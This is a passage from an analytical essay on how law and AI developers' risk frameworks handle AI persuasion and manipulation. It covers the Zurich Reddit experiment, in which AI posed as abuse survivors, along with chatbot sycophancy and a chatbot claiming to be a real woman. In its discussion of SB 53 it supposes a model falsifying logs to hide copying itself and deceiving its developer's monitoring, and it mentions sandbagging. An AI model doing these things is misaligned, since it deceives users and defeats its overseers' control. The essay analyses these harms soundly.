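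No AI law required anyone to report the experiment, and most of it took place before the EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. The Act might not prevent a repeat. It can apply to a Swiss university if people in the EU receive the AI's output, and having an AI pose as a rape survivor looks like a purposefully deceptive technique. But the ban on manipulation also requires significant harm, and a changed opinion about teachers' pay is unlikely to qualify.

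The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Zurich researchers could argue that their system qualifies, although it ran on commercial models such as GPT-4o. If so, the exemption would also free them from the Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. According to the Act's preamble, exempt research must still meet recognised ethical standards, which leaves ethics committees like the one in Zurich to judge whether it does.

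### Data protection law protects against the wrong part

Data protection law looks more promising, because people can break it without injuring anyone. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) explain in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on political opinions unless a narrow exception applies. Article 9 also covers ethnicity, and the Zurich researchers inferred both. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection also covers information that reveals such traits only indirectly.

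The researchers could rely on the exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards, or on the one for information that people have obviously made public themselves. The second exception seems unlikely to cover a trait that a model guessed and the poster never stated.

It is also unclear whether the GDPR applied. The University of Zurich is a public institution subject mainly to its canton's data protection law, though the GDPR can bind organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. No data protection authority appears to have ruled on the case. *PETLP* (2025), a compliance framework for research on social media data, treats the privacy risk assessment as a document that researchers revise throughout a project. Such a revision would have been a natural point to reconsider the switch to profiling.

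If the GDPR applied, a Reddit user who was upset to learn of the profiling might be able to claim compensation. In a 2023 case, an Austrian man sued his country's postal service for calculating which political party he was likely to support. The Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR is not enough for compensation by itself, but that the claimant's distress doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

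However, only about a third of the posters were in the personalised group. Someone who received a generic reply from a fictitious trauma counsellor would have a much weaker claim, because the system used no information about them beyond their post. Data protection law therefore does little about the lies and is most useful against the profiling, which barely affected the results.

### Whether a wrong needs a loss

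The readers arguably lost nothing. They had asked strangers to change their minds, and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post. Because everyone uses a pseudonym, nobody could safely rely on a stranger's life story. The surviving accounts contributed only 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) argued that the effect comes from the words, not their source. On this view, the posters had an ordinary debate, and some may have come away with better opinions.

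Critics reply that deception can wrong people without harming them. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You are no worse off and may never find out, but it was up to you whether to let him in. The Zurich researchers likewise used people's openness to argument in an experiment that those people had a right to refuse.

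Research ethics largely supports this view. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says researchers must inform participants of even low risks. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told Ho that a study's high social value can justify deception, but that consent matters because it "underpins respect for persons". American federal rules, which did not apply in Zurich, allow minimal-risk research without consent only if the study would otherwise be impracticable and researchers show that omitting consent won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.

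The researchers maintained that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people behave differently when they expect someone to persuade them. This is partly true, but researchers can conceal the persuasion while telling people they are in an experiment. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues had signed up for a research chatbot and still didn't know what it would argue.

Some of the Zurich comments relied on rational persuasion and others on deception. A reader can judge the argument that unequal pay will divide a school's teachers without knowing who wrote it, but has to decide whether to believe a man who says an older woman abused him at 15. The researchers' defence is fairly good for comments that contained only arguments, although those still broke the forum's rules. It fails where the poster was persuaded by an invented experience, because the poster then changed an opinion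 on the basis of false evidence, even if the new opinion happened to be correct.

A scheme that counts only outcomes would record no harm to a poster who awarded a delta and never learned who wrote the comment. The distress came later, as a result of the researchers disclosing the experiment. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, said the experiment left him feeling violated, and The Atlantic quotes one of the researchers as having received dozens of death threats. Judging the experiment only by its outcomes would therefore mean blaming the researchers for the disclosure and advising the next team not to disclose.

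Outcome-based schemes could partly avoid this conclusion by counting lost trust as a harm. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether the forum can still serve its purpose if its members suspect one another of being bots. If many people ran such experiments, the damage could be serious. But nobody has measured it, and any one experiment's share might be too small to detect.

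An experiment can violate research ethics even if no injury was measured, but research ethics governs only researchers. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says companies are likely running many more unethical experiments of this kind with even less oversight, and asks regulators to support transparency about all digital experiments on the public. A marketing firm that used the same system to promote a product on the forum would have broken Reddit's rules and perhaps consumer law, but it would not have had to consult an ethics committee.

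## Persuasion in developers' risk frameworks and frontier AI laws

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework in 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and brought back a narrower version in May 2026 in a separate document written for regulators. Listing a danger in a framework can have more effect than a review by Zurich's ethics committee, which could only advise the researchers, because the company promises to withhold a model that crosses a threshold.

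### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, which covered convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, and that a model could make it almost effortless. It therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match, and limited what it would do with a model based on its grade with safeguards in place.

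| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source | Release it |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

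OpenAI wrote that a model rated medium for persuasion would be a significant help with typical scams, and compared it to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. It rated GPT-4o medium in 2024 and released it. The category was meant to block models that could swing an election, not those that could help with ordinary fraud.

It would probably have missed flattery too. For some of its persuasion tests, OpenAI took posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment, and had its own evaluators judge the model's replies. Such a test measures how well a model can argue someone out of an opinion, but a chatbot that tells a man his restaurant plan is brilliant doesn't have to change his mind.

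### Why persuasion came off the list

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, a risk must meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have done it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
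- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Measurement can't have been the whole problem, since the company had been publishing persuasion ratings for its models. Persuasion more likely failed the last three criteria, because fraud and propaganda are old, their effects usually build up slowly, and criminals would have to repeat the Arup fraud thousands of times to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

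OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also bans using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It promised to keep studying how models persuade people and form relationships with them. It also supported industry standards and state laws on tracing where AI content comes from.

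Most of these policies are about politics. They would have given OpenAI grounds to ban Steve Kramer if he had used its tools for the New Hampshire robocall. They offer much less protection to a user whose delusions a chatbot encourages, and none requires the company to withhold a model. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update ten days after the date on the new framework, and soon had to withdraw it because it flattered users.

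Some outsiders objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's second list for risks that don't meet the five criteria but deserve more work, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. His objection is a good one, because the second list seems to be meant for risks that are real but hard to define.

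### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI removed

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets one threshold for it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind would then have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

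This threshold covers slow harm better than OpenAI's did, because it explicitly includes effects that develop "over the course of interactions". But DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. That definition excludes cases like Big sis Billie inviting Thongbue Wongbandue to New York, because nobody was misusing the chatbot. The MIT taxonomy has a similar gap.

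In April 2026 DeepMind also introduced lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes them as a way to manage risks before they become severe. So far DeepMind has set them only for weapons of mass destruction and for models that could evade human oversight, but it says it may add more. A lower threshold for manipulation would be more useful than the existing one for the kinds of harm that have already happened.

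Anthropic has kept manipulation out of its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two of the policy's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems and one covers automated research. According to Anthropic's version history, an update in May 2026 revised one of the weapons thresholds but added none for manipulation. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and will meet any further legal requirements through separate documents. One of these is its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic (2026) describes as covering harmful manipulation.

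OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Company | Manipulation in its own safety framework | Manipulation in its legal compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | Included in May 2026, but with no levels |
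| Google DeepMind | One "exploratory" threshold | No separate document |
| Anthropic | None | Included in December 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each cover manipulation in the document they wrote to comply with the law, but not in the one that sets out their own priorities. This suggests that regulation keeps manipulation on their lists. Because manipulation is missing from Anthropic's main policy, that policy has no threshold for the company's finding that roughly one Claude conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. The rate could double without the policy requiring a response, although the company would be free to act.

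### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The relevant regulation is mainly European. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists four that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

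One misled investor is neither a large population nor, in this sense, a high-stakes decision-maker. Flattery that affects hundreds of millions of users comes closer to qualifying, though a company could deny that the flattery was "strategic" or that it targeted anyone.

A signatory must handle the risk of manipulation in much the same way as the risk of biological weapons. It analyses the risk, including by testing the model, and decides in advance what level is acceptable. It must have safety measures throughout the model's life (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). It must also base its decisions to develop or release a model on whether the risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). The evaluation group METR (2025) wrote a sample framework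 to show what compliance could look like. For each risk, the framework defines tiers based on what a model can do, the safeguards needed at each tier, and an estimate of when the company may reach the next tier.

OpenAI's public document falls well short of that sample on manipulation. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives manipulation a single paragraph, which has no tiers and calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. The document is a summary, so the version for regulators may contain more.

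OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This argument is convincing for influence operations, which make up most of the company's definition of harmful manipulation. A test can show that a model writes good propaganda, but not that somebody will use it to run many fake accounts. The argument is weaker for a chatbot's effect on its own users. Developers can test before release whether a model endorses a reckless plan, and OpenAI has tested for sycophancy since the GPT-4o update.

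Companies don't have to sign the Code. PPC Land reported in July 2025, a few months after Wongbandue's death, that Meta had refused to, citing legal uncertainties. The Act's duties on systemic risk still apply to any Meta model that is capable enough, but Meta has to show in another way that it meets them.

### Whether persuasive models are harmful models

The usefulness of a threshold for manipulation depends on the quality of the test used to apply it. Google DeepMind (2026) published one of the largest sets of tests so far, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded each participant's attitude to a topic in public policy, finance or health. They then randomly assigned participants to talk to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, talk to a model without such instructions, or use no AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes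 again and gave participants a chance to act, for example by making a simulated investment or choosing a dietary supplement. They then told all participants what the study was about.

DeepMind measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how well it changes what people believe or do (efficacy). The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but it was least effective on health. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A company could therefore misjudge a model's influence if it only counted manipulative sentences, and could miss repeated failed attempts to manipulate people if it only measured influence.

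Neither number measures harm, because the same persuasive skill can help people or hurt them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer. Participants followed the AI's suggestion about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%. When the AI argued for correct answers, participants' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points compared with people who had no persuader. When it argued for wrong ones, accuracy fell by about 15 points, and participants earned less.

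A limit on persuasive ability alone would therefore restrict models that talk people out of mistakes as much as models that talk them into mistakes. But the two kinds of model may not be equally likely in practice. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. So a company that optimises a model for influence may make it less accurate without intending to, much as OpenAI got flattery by optimising for approval. An evaluator could check for this by measuring the accuracy of a model's claims during persuasion tests.

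These experiments also share an ethical limit that better design can't easily remove. Researchers can't let a model talk people out of their savings or medication, so they use small payments, hypothetical investments and short conversations. The worst documented cases took weeks or months and involved people in distress, whom an ethics committee would probably exclude.

### Deceiving the developer and deceiving the user

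American law on the most capable models pays much less attention to manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. The quoted phrases below are as Sidhu and colleagues give them:

1. "Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
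2. Harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become real.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if this kills or injures someone.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth kind makes deception reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only when the model deceives its developer. If a model falsifies its activity logs so that the developer's engineers won't notice it copying itself to another server, the company may have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The fourth kind does not cover a chatbot that tells a confused 76-year-old man it is a real woman waiting for him, even if he dies on the way to meet her. If the chatbot was acting within its developer's rules, the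 death also involved no loss of control and no theft of the model's weights.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. One death alone falls far below this threshold. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These crimes include theft by false pretences, so a model that defrauded people on its own initiative could qualify. But it would have to take more than $1 billion in one incident, about 40 times the amount taken in the Arup fraud. The Arup fraud would not count however large the loss, because humans directed it.

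Deception of the developer deserves special treatment because a company that can't trust its own monitoring can't vouch for any of its other safeguards, which puts everyone at risk. That justifies the fourth category, but it doesn't explain why a user's death counts only if there are 50 other deaths.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final text adopts California's definition. Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that Illinois uses essentially the same definition and that both states shorten the deadline to 72 hours. They add that none of the incidents in which AI agents broke out and hacked outside systems has clearly met the definition. A misleading conversation is therefore unlikely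 to meet it.

Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could make companies keep their promises, but they are unlikely to reveal much about a risk on which a company has promised little. California's SB 53 has a related weakness, because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to be vague about any risk it finds hard to control. OpenAI's document also serves as its SB 53 framework, so the company is unlikely to face this penalty over persuasion, for which the document sets no threshold.

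### Whom experts hold responsible

The experts in the largest recent survey would put more of the burden on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports the survey, which asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, using the MIT repository's categories. It ran for three rounds under the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

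The experts considered developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all the risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. They rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. One expert wrote that affected people lack "the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. These ratings are at odds with OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, in which the company blames a user's misuse of the product.

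The experts were less sure how much the risks of human-computer interaction matter. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but only 20th of 24 for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may leave out something that worries people, or that experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, which the severity ratings would miss because experts rated only the risks they knew well.

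The categories probably also affected the result. The experts ranked "dangerous capabilities" among the most severe risks, a category that includes persuasion and manipulation alongside weapons development and hacking. A model's ability to influence people therefore falls under one of the highest-ranked risks, while people's excessive trust in the model falls under one of the lowest.

### How long the list should be

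Developers have sound reasons for keeping their lists of risks short. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention. A safety team that must stop releases over both biological weapons and an overfriendly tone may do both jobs badly. A short list also makes it easier to tell when a developer has broken a commitment. Most people can agree that a model shouldn't help a novice make a nerve agent, but unacceptable persuasion is harder to define because advertisers, doctors and campaigners all try to change what people believe and do. A government that could block a model for being too persuasive would also have power over political speech, which American courts would probably resist.

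DeepMind adds that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other risks do and that society can defend itself. This is plausible for propaganda, which journalists and opponents can see and answer, but less so for private conversations, where nobody else is present to disagree and the user may not welcome disagreement.

The main argument for including manipulation is that the current criteria exclude it almost by definition. They cover only immediate harms on a huge scale, which leaves out any harm that affects people separately and slowly, however many it affects. OpenAI estimates that over a million people a week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if only one in a thousand of them came to serious harm, more than 1,000 people would be affected, but not in a single incident that could be compared with a threshold of 50.

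Developers could have a separate duty to test, before each release, how often a model endorses false beliefs, claims to be human or discourages people from seeking other advice, and then to report the same rates from real use. This would work better than adding "persuasion" back to the catastrophic list, which would not fix the problem because the 2023 version measured the wrong thing and GPT-4o would have passed it anyway. The duty would avoid the problem of persuasive speech in general, because it covers a few specific behaviours that a company has little reason to defend. It would also not affect the teams working on weapons and cyberattack risks. The difficulty is deciding who sets the passing mark. OpenAI has promised to block a launch over a model's personality if necessary, but it sets the limit on flattery itself.
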